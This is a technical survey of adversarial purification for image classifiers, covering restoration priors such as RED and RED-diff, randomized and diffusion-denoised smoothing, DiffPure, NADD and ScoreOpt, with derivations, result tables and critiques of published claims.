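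RED-diff uses one noise level per iteration, from high to low, so it recovers large structures before details. This order worked clearly better than random or ascending order. Using 25 noise levels at once for 40 iterations smeared fine textures. But the argument that each iteration gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient requires t to be random. With a descending schedule, the last iterations use only low noise, so the final image depends on the schedule and the optimiser as well as on the objective. A small learning rate gave more accurate images, while a large one gave more realistic images.

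The added noise is essential for filling in missing pixels. When Mardani and colleagues ran the denoisers on x without adding noise, the image stayed close to its masked starting point. It also got stuck when they added noise at only one level. Bigdeli and Zwicker (2017), in *Image Restoration using Autoencoding Priors*, had found that adding noise before denoising improved super-resolution by about 1.7 dB. They reasoned that a denoiser trained only on noisy images behaves poorly on an input without noise. *Plug-and-Play image restoration with Stochastic deNOising REgularization* (2024) builds a regulariser on the same idea.

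### Restoration results

The main experiments used a published diffusion model and 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels. Inpainting means filling in masked pixels. LPIPS compares two images using the internal features of a neural network, and lower scores are better. Accuracy is the share of restored images that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, labels correctly. DDRM is another sampler that works only with linear measurements.

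| Method | Inpainting: PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Accuracy | Super-resolution, 4×: PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 21.27 | 0.26 | 58.2% | 24.83 | 0.16 | 71.5% |
| ΠGDM | 20.30 | 0.12 | 67.8% | 25.25 | 0.15 | 71.0% |
| DDRM | 20.72 | 0.14 | 68.6% | 25.32 | 0.23 | 63.9% |
| RED-diff | 23.29 | 0.10 | 72.0% | 25.95 | 0.25 | 66.7% |

RED-diff was best at inpainting on every measure. In super-resolution it had the highest PSNR, but the classifier did better on images from DPS and ΠGDM. This matters for purification because the restoration closest to the original in squared error is not always the easiest to classify.

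When Mardani and colleagues added noise of level 0.1 to the masked images, RED-diff reached 18.92 dB, ahead of DPS at 16.98 dB and ΠGDM at 16.15 dB. All three methods ran for 100 steps. Accuracy on RED-diff's images was only 43.3%, compared with 42.4% for ΠGDM. The experiments do not include images damaged by noise alone, which would be the closest match to attacked images.

On magnetic resonance scans of brains with four-fold undersampling, RED-diff scored 37.1 dB, compared with 36.3 dB for a sampler that used the same diffusion model. RED-diff also did better on knee scans with twelve-fold undersampling (33.2 dB compared with 31.4 dB), although the diffusion model had been trained only on brain scans.

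The largest gaps between RED-diff and DPS were in two nonlinear tasks, but they are less informative because DPS essentially failed at both, even after tuning. DPS reached 6.4 dB in nonlinear deblurring and 7.94 dB in recovering overexposed images, and a uniform mid-grey picture scores at least 6 dB on any image. RED-diff reached 45.00 and 25.23 dB. In phase retrieval, which reconstructs an image from the magnitudes of its Fourier transform, both methods did badly, with RED-diff at 10.53 dB and DPS at 9.99 dB.

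One RED-diff step took 0.05 seconds per inpainted image, compared with 0.23 for DPS and 0.24 for ΠGDM. At the settings used, 1,000 steps of RED-diff would take about 50 seconds and 100 steps of ΠGDM about 24. RED-diff also works with fewer steps. In a separate test, it reached 23.13 dB after 100 steps and 23.86 dB after 1,000. Mardani and colleagues list a lack of diversity as its main limitation, since it searches for one probable image. This matters less for purification, because the classifier needs only one image.

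RED-diff is still a standard baseline. Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, test it alongside newer methods on medical scans and examine its stability.

### Score distillation

*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) had already used the RED-diff gradient to make 3D objects from text. It starts with a random 3D model, renders it from a random angle, adds noise to the rendering and runs a diffusion model that takes the text as an extra input. It then adjusts the 3D model's parameters so that the renderings look like images that fit the text.

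Poole and colleagues first tried minimising the squared error in the predicted noise, but this did not give realistic images even when they optimised pixels directly, without a 3D model. They acknowledge that Graikos and colleagues made this loss work with carefully chosen schedules, but found it brittle and hard to tune. By the chain rule, its gradient is a product of the noise error ε̂ − ε, the network's Jacobian and the derivative of the rendering. The Jacobian takes a lot of computation and is poorly conditioned at low noise. They left it out, which worked much better, and then showed that the remaining expression is the gradient of a weighted KL divergence. They called the method score distillation sampling, although it works by optimisation.

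If the parameters are the pixels, this gives the RED-diff penalty gradient, apart from the weights. *Score Jacobian Chaining* (2022) derives a similar update without introducing the network's Jacobian. In its experiments, performance was comparable with and without subtracting ε. Score distillation is still used for 3D generation, for example in *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025).

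In code, leaving out the Jacobian is a one-word change called a stop-gradient, which makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates. RED-diff applies it to the noise error and uses the loss

‖Hx − y‖² + λ_t · stop[ε̂(x_t, t) − ε]ᵀx

The derivative of the second term is exactly λ_t(ε̂ − ε). But the algorithm does not minimise the term's value as a penalty, so a plot of this loss during a run gives little information about progress.

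Papers often summarise RED-diff by its squared-error objective, which can mislead anyone who implements it. *Principled Design of Diffusion-based Optimizers for Inverse Problems* (2026), for instance, places the signal-to-noise weights on the squared error, but Mardani and colleagues derived them for the gradient. Differentiating the squared error with the same weights would bring back the Jacobian and give a different algorithm.

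### Two penalties called RED

A similar confusion affects RED itself. The penalty that Romano and colleagues published in 2017 is ½xᵀ(x − D(x)), and *SUD²* (2023) restates it correctly. But Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, a method for removing adversarial perturbations, give the RED penalty as

½‖x − D(x)‖²

This is half the squared residual, an alternative that Romano and colleagues set aside and Hurault and colleagues later used to build their denoiser. Bigdeli and Zwicker used the squared residual as their prior in 2017 and computed its gradient by backpropagating through the denoiser. *Deep Mean-Shift Priors for Image Restoration* (2017), which extends their work, instead uses the residual itself as the gradient of a smoothed log-prior.

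With J as the Jacobian of D, the gradient of ½‖x − D(x)‖² is

(I − J)ᵀ(x − D(x))

The two penalties give different results for the symmetric two-pixel denoiser, which halves the contrast between the pixels. At x = (1, 0) the denoiser returns (0.75, 0.25), so the gradient of the 2017 penalty is (0.25, −0.25). The gradient of the squared penalty is this vector multiplied by I − J, which halves it to (0.125, −0.125). With y = (1, 0) and λ = 2, RED gives (0.75, 0.25), while minimising the squared version gives (0.833, 0.167).

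A stop-gradient removes the discrepancy. If the software holds D(x) fixed at (0.75, 0.25) while differentiating ½‖x − D(x)‖², the gradient is x − D(x) = (0.25, −0.25), as in RED. At each step of their algorithm, Wesego and Rooshenas compute a denoised target, treat it as a constant and move x towards it. Their updates therefore follow the residual, as RED's do, although fully differentiating the penalty in their text would give different updates.

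For a linear denoiser with a symmetric matrix, the 2017 gradient multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue μ by 1 − μ, and the gradient of the squared penalty multiplies it by (1 − μ)². If the denoiser weakens a pattern by 1%, these factors are 0.01 and 0.0001. So at the same λ, the squared penalty has almost no effect on a disturbance that the denoiser barely changes, which is the kind an attacker would look for.

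The two gradients can even point in opposite directions. Suppose an image has one pixel, whose clean value is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and D is the ideal denoiser for noise of level 0.5. At x = 0.1, D returns about 0.38, so the residual is −0.28 and a RED step raises x towards 1. The slope of D there is about 3.4, so the gradient of the squared penalty is about (1 − 3.4) × (−0.28), or 0.68. Descending this gradient lowers x towards 0, halfway between the two possible clean values. At x = 0, both clean values are equally likely, so D returns 0. The residual is therefore zero, and the squared penalty has a minimum there.

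Bigdeli and Zwicker recognised that their prior could have such false minima in regions of low probability. They never observed one in practice, which they attributed to the data term pulling the solution towards natural images. When the measurement is an attacked image, however, the data term pulls x towards that image.

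## Treating an attacked image as a noisy measurement

An attacked image x_adv = x + δ fits the measurement model y = Hx + e if H is the identity, y is x_adv and e is δ. Wesego and Rooshenas pose purification in these terms, as a search for the image x that minimises

‖x − x_adv‖² / 2σ² + λρ(x)

The problem is to separate the perturbation δ from the image. RED and plug-and-play can run on this objective unchanged, but most of the assumptions behind its data term are false for an attack.

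### How δ differs from noise

The squared distance in the data term is correct for white Gaussian noise that is independent of the image. An attacker's δ instead has a strict size limit. If that limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the clean image lies in a box that extends 8/255 from x_adv in each direction. A data term based on this alone would be zero inside the box and infinite outside it. The Gaussian term is lowest at x_adv, so it pulls every estimate towards an image that contains the whole perturbation.

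δ also depends on x and on the classifier, so an exact formula for P(x_adv | x) would have to describe both the network and the attack algorithm. A defender facing unknown attacks cannot write one down, although some researchers now train models of it on generated attacks. The dependence on x also makes denoisers less effective. If non-local means averages a hundred matching patches, independent noise falls to a tenth of its strength, but a perturbation that shifts all hundred patches in the same way does not shrink at all.

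The goal also differs, since restoration methods usually aim for a small pixel error, while a purifier succeeds if the classifier gives the right label. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits the length of δ to 1.74 and the mean squared error to (8/255)², so every attacked image has a PSNR of at least 30 dB. At the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the minimum is about 41 dB. Yet a normally trained network misclassifies every attacked image at 8/255. RED-diff's inpainted ImageNet photographs averaged only 23.29 dB, but ResNet-50 labelled 72% of them correctly. The datasets differ, but PSNR gives little information about whether a purifier works.

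### What RED does to a perturbation

In the two-pixel example, RED with a linear denoiser and λ = 2 preserved the average of the two pixels and halved their difference. Suppose the clean image is (0.5, 0.3) and the attacker's perturbation δ adds 0.03 to both pixels. This changes only the average, so RED removes none of δ.

If the attacker instead adds 0.03 to the first pixel and subtracts it from the second, the attacked image is (0.53, 0.27) and RED returns (0.465, 0.335). RED shrinks a given pattern by the same factor whether it came from the image or the attacker, so the perturbation's contribution to the contrast falls from 0.06 to 0.03 and the image's own contrast from 0.2 to 0.1. Each pixel is now 0.035 away from its clean value, compared with 0.03 before the restoration.

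Real denoisers adapt to the image. They can remove a faint pattern from a clear sky while preserving a similar pattern in brickwork, so they can separate some perturbations from the image. But a perturbation that resembles plausible image content is likely to survive.

### Restoration defences before diffusion models

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, used a restoration objective with a different H. They kept a random half of the pixels and looked for an image that agreed with them and had low total variation. Discarding pixels removes part of δ, and the penalty smooths what remains. Against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence, this gave 30–40% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76% on clean images. Guo and colleagues expected the random choice of pixels and the difficulty of differentiating the optimisation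 to deter better-informed attackers. Neither did, because BPDA avoids differentiating the defence by running the purifier normally and treating it as the identity when computing gradients. Lin, Pfister and Zhang (2019), in *White-Box Adversarial Defense via Self-Supervised Data Estimation*, list the defence's accuracy under BPDA as 0%.

Lin and colleagues' method, RIDE, fits a small untrained network to each attacked image, much as the Deep Image Prior does. In their example, the network's output first approached the clean image and was classified correctly, then drifted towards the attacked image. To prevent this drift, RIDE adds Gaussian noise to both the network's input and its target. Every 2,000 steps, it also replaces the target with a mix of 90% old target and 10% new estimate.

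RIDE took about 140 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Its accuracy was 47.6% under PGD when the attacker did not know about the defence, compared with 30.1% for total-variation minimisation. Under BPDA it reached 43% on ImageNet and 76% on CIFAR-10, apparently a large improvement on earlier defences. These results are evidence that BPDA's gradients were of little use against RIDE, but only weak evidence that RIDE removes δ. In the same test on handwritten digits, the classifier without any defence also labelled about 98% of the attacked images correctly, so the attack had failed to produce adversarial examples.

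### Adding noise to obtain a guarantee

Another approach is to add Gaussian noise to the attacked image before denoising it. The denoiser then receives x + δ + n, where n is the kind of disturbance it was trained to remove and is much larger than δ. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, used this idea to obtain a provable defence. They classify many noisy copies of the input, each after denoising, and take a majority vote:

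g(x) = the class that f(D(x + n)) returns most often

Here f is the unchanged classifier and n has a fixed noise level σ. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. By a theorem from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the outcome. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.32. In practice, the program estimates the probabilities from a finite number of votes, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

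The proof works because δ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote shares of any procedure applied to the copies can change by at most a known amount. The denoiser only has to remove n well enough for the classifier to recognise the picture, which raises p_A; it does not have to remove δ. *NADD* describes denoised smoothing as removing the perturbation directly, but Salman and colleagues say that their denoisers are not meant to do this.

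The length of a perturbation δ should be compared with the noise's standard deviation along δ. On CIFAR-10, with noise of level 0.25, that standard deviation is only 0.25, so a perturbation of length 1.74, the maximum under the ℓ∞ budget, shifts the cloud of noisy images by seven standard deviations. The common explanation that the noise hides the perturbation relies on the noise's total length, which is about 14, or eight times the maximum length of δ. This comparison is misleading because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions. The certified radius is therefore proportional to σ and not to the total length of the noise.

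Salman and colleagues trained DnCNN and another denoising network for each noise level. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 correctly classified 4% of images with a certified radius of about 0.5 without a denoiser, and 33% with one. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52%. On CIFAR-10, training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's label gave better certificates than training it to minimise pixel error.

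### A diffusion model as a one-step denoiser

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the purpose-trained denoiser with an existing diffusion model. They found the time t at which σ = s_t/a_t, multiplied the noisy image by a_t to match the model's training data, and ran the network once. On ImageNet, this certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5. Part of the improvement came from a stronger classifier. On CIFAR-10, a classifier pretrained on a much larger dataset reached 63.0% at the same radius, compared with 55.7% for a standard one trained only on CIFAR-10.

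The table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet. The column for radius 0 is the accuracy without an attack.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Adding more noise extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The zeros appear because even a unanimous vote over the 10,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 3.2σ. The guarantees also cover little of the usual ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, covering the whole budget would require a radius of 1.74, and the best of these systems certified only 36.4% of images at a radius of 1.0.

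Carlini and colleagues also tested how closely the noise has to match the denoiser's training. A denoiser trained only at σ = 0.5 gave 60.1% accuracy on images with that much noise, but 14.5% on images at σ = 0.25. This drop is a good reason to add noise at a known level before denoising. A model trained on the full range of levels reached 85.5% at σ = 0.25 and 72.3% at σ = 0.5, which was more accurate than the denoisers trained specifically for those levels.

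Running the diffusion model through its usual many random steps produced sharper pictures than a single step did, but the classifier recognised them less often. The sampler had added false details, some of which belonged to other classes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to errors that accumulate over the steps. But a deterministic sampler with 18 steps raised the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8%.

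*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to a multi-step process that adapts to the input. Each step is treated as a noisy query that reveals a limited amount about the image, and adding up these limits bounds the influence of δ. With one way of guiding the steps, the method improved both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

### DiffPure

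DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, has neither the guarantee nor the vote. It adds noise to x_adv once, up to the level of a chosen time t* in the diffusion schedule. It then runs the diffusion model's random sampling process from t* back to 0 and passes the result to the classifier. The sampling has no data term, so the noised image is its only link to the measurement. The choice of t* therefore plays the role of λ in RED. Increasing t* gives the prior more influence and lets the result move further from x_adv.

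Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise reduces the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images. The same result holds for any two distributions, including pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, so it does not establish that noise removes the attack before it removes the class. *NADD* similarly objects that the theorem does not guarantee that the purified image has the original label.

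DiffPure's other theorem bounds the distance between the purified and clean images by ‖δ‖ plus terms that grow with t*. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, where DiffPure returns the attacked image unchanged. The theorem therefore explains why too much noise is harmful, but not why adding some noise helps.

The ideal denoiser for normally distributed values keeps a share v/(v + s²) of its input, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. For a pattern whose strength has variance v = 0.01 across natural images, this share is 91% at s = 8/255 and 14% at s = 0.25. At higher s, the denoiser removes more of δ along this pattern, but it also removes the same share of the true signal. A sampler then replaces the lost signal with plausible detail, which may be wrong.

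In the CIFAR-10 tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. On a time scale from 0 to 1, the best t* was about 0.075 to 0.1 for the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, and about 0.15 for an attack that slightly distorts the shapes in an image. The best noise level also depends on the classification task. For deciding whether a face wears glasses, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.5 and still had 93.77% clean accuracy, probably because glasses are large enough to stay visible under heavy noise.

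At t* = 0.1, DiffPure reached 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but a later re-evaluation with PGD measured only 46.84% robust accuracy for the same type of classifier. Randomness accounted for much of the original robust accuracy, since a deterministic sampler with the same diffusion model reached only 39.86%, despite slightly higher clean accuracy of 90.79%. The random steps may remove more of δ, but they also make it harder for an attacker to find a perturbation that works every time.

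### A similar method from one of RED's inventors

Blau, Kawar, Elad and colleagues (2022) developed nearly the same method at about the same time in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models*. They start at step 140 of a diffusion schedule and use every tenth step on the way back, which makes attacks on the whole system feasible to compute. The purifier lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.60% to 86.28%.

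Robust accuracy at 8/255 depended on what the attacker knew. It was 82.33% when the attacker knew only the classifier, 77.65% under BPDA with EOT, and 63.40% when the attacker also differentiated through the purifier. The accuracy of an earlier purifier that added noise only at the start fell from 80.49% to 31.42% across the same three attacks.

Blau and colleagues' main claim is that their purifier works across different kinds of attack. In a separate comparison, it averaged 39.70% over two ℓ∞ and two ℓ2 budgets, while the best adversarially trained network averaged 38.16%. That network did much better on the attack used in its training, scoring 66.35% against the purifier's 51.05%. On the first 1,000 test images, the purifier scored 61.54% at 8/255, about ten points higher than in the main comparison. This gap is too large to be due to chance, so the attack settings probably differed.

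Attacks on the undefended classifier produced perturbations with no visible meaning. One proposed explanation is that the classifier's decision boundaries run nearly parallel to the surface of natural images, so the shortest way across a boundary leads off the surface. Denoisers should remove such perturbations well. When the attacker targeted the purifier and classifier together, the perturbations concentrated on the object and changed its appearance. The published examples cover only five images, but they fit the prediction, based on the shrink factor, that an informed attacker will use directions the denoiser preserves.

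### Higher noise and a pull towards the input

Later methods were designed to use more noise without losing the picture. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes two that guide sampling with the attacked image. This restores the data term of the inverse problem, but it also brings back the original difficulty, because the guidance moves the sample towards an image that contains δ. *NADD* reports that one such method rebuilt the perturbation and had poor robustness once the attacker used full gradients.

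*NADD*, from January 2026, limits this pull. In its main ablation experiments, it raises the noise level to 16, while pixel values are of order 1. Even averaging all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would leave noise of about 0.29, so little survives beyond the overall brightness and colour. At each denoising step, the method mixes the diffusion model's direction with a pull towards a target x_adv + u, where u has a random direction and a length drawn from a chosen range. The possible targets therefore form a ring around the attacked image. The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops at a chosen noise level.

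The ring is meant to keep the result far enough from x_adv to avoid reconstructing δ. But an offset of length 0.5 typically has a component of only 0.01 along any given direction, so it can hardly cancel the perturbation. The noise level at which the pull stops seems to matter more. When the pull continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero. Stopping it at a noise level of about 0.4 to 0.6 worked much better, because the diffusion model could then finish without being drawn back towards δ. Stopping earlier lowered clean accuracy.

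On ImageNet, *NADD* reached 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. DiffPure reached 38.71% robust accuracy, and a method that repeats purification eight times reached 42.15%. *NADD*'s lead over the repeated method is about the size of the sampling error for a test of 512 images, but *NADD* is clearly faster, taking 1.08 seconds per image compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for the repeated method.

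On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy under PGD was 59.52%, below the 66.01% of an adversarially trained network of the same type. The researchers leave attacks tailored to the correction step for future work. Wesego and Rooshenas reported in May 2026 that methods that optimise the image directly have been more resilient to adaptive attacks than standard diffusion purification.

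## Recovering the image by minimising denoising error

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) introduced a purifier of this kind, ScoreOpt, in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*. ScoreOpt adds noise to the current image, denoises the result with a diffusion model and adjusts the image to reduce the difference between it and the denoised version. The model usually recovers a natural image from moderate noise fairly well, so reducing this denoising error should move an attacked image towards natural ones. DiffPure has to work back through a sequence of noise levels, while ScoreOpt can use any level at any step.

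### From the posterior to a denoising error

ScoreOpt starts from the posterior over clean images, p(x | x_adv), which is proportional to p(x_adv | x) p(x). The diffusion model supplies the prior p(x), but only through its scores, so nobody can evaluate the posterior directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate it with a simpler distribution q. The KL divergence from q to the posterior is never negative. Writing it out and applying Bayes' rule gives

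−log p(x_adv) ≤ E_q[−log p(x_adv | x)] + KL(q ‖ p)

The left side does not depend on q, and the gap between the two sides is the divergence from q to the posterior. Lowering the right side therefore brings q closer to the posterior. The first term on the right is the data term, and the second is the prior.

The next step bounds the second term using scores. Let x_t = x + σε be a noisy copy of x, this time without any reduction in contrast. Then

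KL(q ‖ p) ≤ E[w(t) ‖score(x_t) − ∇log q(x_t | x)‖²]

where score(x_t) comes from the network and the noise schedule determines the weight w(t).

Zhang and colleagues then let q contain a single image x, as Graikos and colleagues had done. The noisy copies of x follow a bell curve centred on x, so ∇log q(x_t | x) = (x − x_t)/σ². By Tweedie's formula, the network's score is (D(x_t) − x_t)/σ². Subtracting one from the other cancels x_t and leaves (D(x_t) − x)/σ², so the bound becomes

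E[(w(t)/σ⁴) ‖D(x + σε) − x‖²]

The paper misprints the weight as w/σ², but this doesn't affect the method, which replaces the whole weight with 1. That replacement does change the balance between noise levels. In the bound, the squared error has a weight of 1/σ³ per unit of σ, so an error at σ = 0.4 should count 3.4 times as much as an equal error at σ = 0.6, but ScoreOpt weights them equally.

The resulting objective, E‖D(x + σε) − x‖², is the squared residual ‖x − D(x)‖² with noise added to the denoiser's input and averaged over. It is not a noisy version of the 2017 RED penalty. ScoreOpt uses the objective's full gradient, including the term with the network's Jacobian, which RED-diff omits.

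In the earlier example of a pixel whose clean value is −1 or 1, the squared residual had a false minimum at 0. Adding noise before denoising removes it. With noise of level 0.5, the expected squared error is about 0.64 at x = 0 and 0.07 at x = 1, and it falls as x moves away from 0. The error is high at x = 0 because the noise pushes the pixel to one side or the other, and the denoiser then returns a value close to −1 or 1.

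### Three choices of data term

The first term of the bound needs p(x_adv | x), which the defender does not know. The simplest of the three objectives leaves it out:

E‖D(x + σε) − x‖²

The search uses the input, x_adv, only as its starting point. Zhang and colleagues found that after enough steps, accuracy dropped sharply on both clean and attacked images. The image had drifted towards images that are typical under the model and had lost the content that determined its label. The number of steps therefore acts as a data term, much as t* does in DiffPure.

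The second objective adds the usual squared distance, λ‖x − x_adv‖². The added term preserved clean accuracy but greatly reduced robust accuracy, and the results depended heavily on λ. Zhang and colleagues justify the term by assuming a Gaussian perturbation.

Their third objective, score regularisation, compares denoised versions of the current and attacked images:

E[‖D(x + σε₁) − x‖² + ‖D(x + σε₁) − D(x_adv + σε₂)‖²]

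The second part does not penalise any difference between x and x_adv that the denoiser removes, so it does not draw x back towards that part of the perturbation.

The objectives can be compared exactly when the denoiser is linear. Suppose the denoiser multiplies some pattern by μ, and the attacked image contains an amount b of that pattern. Minimising the first objective leaves none of the pattern unless μ = 1. Minimising the second leaves λb/(λ + (1 − μ)²), and minimising the third leaves μ²b/(μ² + (1 − μ)²). The table shows the share of the pattern that remains if the optimisation runs to convergence.

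| Share kept by one denoising pass (μ) | No data term | Squared distance, λ = 1 | Score regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 55% | 1% |

With the squared distance, more than half of a pattern remains even if the denoiser would have removed nine tenths of it. Score regularisation instead keeps nearly all of a pattern that the denoiser mostly keeps and removes nearly all of one that it mostly removes. This fits the experiments, in which clean and robust accuracy levelled off with more steps and robust accuracy stayed close to its best value. Changing the weight on the new term also made little difference. But if a perturbation is made of patterns that the denoiser mostly keeps, score regularisation removes less of it than a single denoising pass does.

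Zhang and colleagues found that the objective without a data term also worked well for short runs. It is faster and needs less memory because it does not denoise a copy of x_adv.

### ScoreOpt-O and ScoreOpt-N

Both algorithms take the attacked image, a diffusion model, a range of noise levels, a step size η and the numbers of iterations. ScoreOpt-O optimises the image itself:

1. Set x to x_adv.
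2. Draw a noise level σ at random from the range, and draw two noise images, ε₁ and ε₂.
3. Form the noisy copies x + σε₁ and x_adv + σε₂.
4. Denoise both copies and compute the loss. (Without a data term, only the first copy is needed.)
5. Differentiate the loss with respect to x and move x against the gradient by a step of size η.
6. Return to line 2 until M steps are complete, then output x.

ScoreOpt-N optimises a noisy copy, which it denoises at the end of each round:

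1. Set x to x_adv.
2. Draw σ and ε₁, and form the noisy image z = x + σε₁.
3. Draw a fresh ε₂ and form x_adv + σε₂.
4. Compute the loss, with D(z) as the denoised current image, and move z against the gradient.
5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 until z has moved N times.
6. Replace x with D(z).
7. Return to line 2 until M rounds are complete, then output x.

The experiments used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each pixel value. They used fairly low noise levels to preserve detail.

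For line 4 of ScoreOpt-N, Zhang and colleagues write that differentiating with respect to z is equivalent to differentiating with respect to x. This is true only if x moves with z, but their printed algorithm keeps x fixed during the inner loop. The gradient then lacks the part that pulls x towards its denoised version, and in the first round minimising the loss moves D(z) towards the attacked image. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the denoising in line 6 probably removed most of the adversarial perturbation.

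### Published results

Zhang and colleagues tested ScoreOpt against two attacks on the combined purifier and classifier. Both use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the attacker's gradients over several runs of a random defence. BPDA+EOT took 50 steps and averaged 15 runs at each step. PGD+EOT took 20 steps, averaged 20 runs at each, and approximated the purifier's gradient by differentiating through a single denoising pass. The classifiers were WRN-28-10, a standard 28-layer network, and the larger WRN-70-16. The attacks could change an image by at most 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

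The table gives accuracy in per cent for ScoreOpt-N. The last column is the best adversarially trained network in the same comparison.

| Data and classifier | Attack | Clean | Robust | DiffPure, robust | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | BPDA+EOT, ℓ∞ | 93.44 | 90.59 | 81.40 | – |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | PGD+EOT, ℓ∞ | 95.02 | 67.68 | 51.25 | 66.01 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | PGD+EOT, ℓ∞ | 95.18 | 71.48 | 57.03 | 72.46 |
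| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | PGD+EOT, ℓ2 | 94.99 | 86.78 | 82.11 | 86.14 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | PGD+EOT, ℓ2 | 95.18 | 87.11 | 84.80 | 86.72 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | BPDA+EOT, ℓ∞ | 75.98 | 65.43 | 48.83 | – |

The 90.59% result was the first above 90% for a purifier under BPDA+EOT, but the same classifier with ScoreOpt-N scored 23 points lower under PGD+EOT. The comparison with adversarial training should use the lower figure, on which ScoreOpt clearly beat DiffPure and roughly matched the adversarially trained networks. The tests used 512 images, so the standard error is about two points, which is larger than any gap between ScoreOpt and those networks.

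The two figures also come from different purifier settings. ScoreOpt-N took 5 steps at a noise level of 0.5 against BPDA+EOT, and 20 steps at 0.25 against PGD+EOT. A real defender would have to choose one setting without knowing the attack. Nearby noise levels gave similar results under BPDA+EOT (92.19% at 0.4 and 89.26% at 0.6), but there is no score for one fixed setting under both attacks.

ScoreOpt-O did worse on CIFAR-10, with 82.85% accuracy under BPDA+EOT. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its accuracy under the same attack was 66.99%, slightly higher than ScoreOpt-N's, but its clean accuracy was six points lower.

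Purification had its largest advantage over adversarial training on attacks that were not used in that training. With WRN-70-16, ScoreOpt kept 93.36% accuracy under StAdv, the shape-distorting attack that Nie and colleagues also used. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 3.13%, and one trained against ℓ2 attacks scored 5.27%. Under ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network scored 71.68% and ScoreOpt scored 87.11%. Purifying images before passing them to an adversarially trained classifier gave 72.57% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, barely above the 72.46% that the classifier scored without purification.

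ScoreOpt beats both adversarially trained networks on only four of the ten types of ordinary image damage in Zhang and colleagues' table (fog and three kinds of noise), although they write that it consistently outperforms adversarial training on most types. With Gaussian noise, it raised the plain classifier's accuracy from 25.71% to 89.94%. On pixelated images, it reached 86.36%, below the ℓ2-trained network's 92.0%.

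ScoreOpt is fast if five steps are enough. Each ScoreOpt step takes about twice as long as a denoising step because it also differentiates through the network. Five denoising steps took 0.19 seconds per image and 100 took 3.34 seconds, so five ScoreOpt steps should take about 0.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues compare these five steps with purifiers that need nearly 100, but in their CIFAR-100 test, the robust accuracy of step-by-step denoising peaked at 20 steps, which take 0.63 seconds. ScoreOpt would take about 1.3 seconds for the 20 steps it used against PGD+EOT.

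Zhang and colleagues say the main practical limitation is the memory needed for the Jacobian, which kept them from running stronger benchmarks. They also do not prove that the optimisation converges.

### Likelihood maximisation inside a box

In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same objective with a hard limit in place of a data term. Their likelihood maximisation looks for the image that minimises

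E‖ε̂(x_t, t) − ε‖² subject to ‖x − x_adv‖∞ ≤ η

The error here is in the predicted noise instead of the denoised image, which amounts to weighting the noise levels differently. The constraint keeps x in a box around x_adv, which suits an ℓ∞ attack if η is at least as large as the attacker's budget. The box also stops the drift that ruins long runs when ScoreOpt has no data term. But choosing the box requires the defender to guess the type and size of the attack.

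In the complete system, the diffusion model also replaces the classifier. A version trained with labels predicts the noise once for each class, and by Bayes' rule the class with the smallest error is the most probable. On CIFAR-10, the system reached 75.67% robust accuracy against adaptive ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

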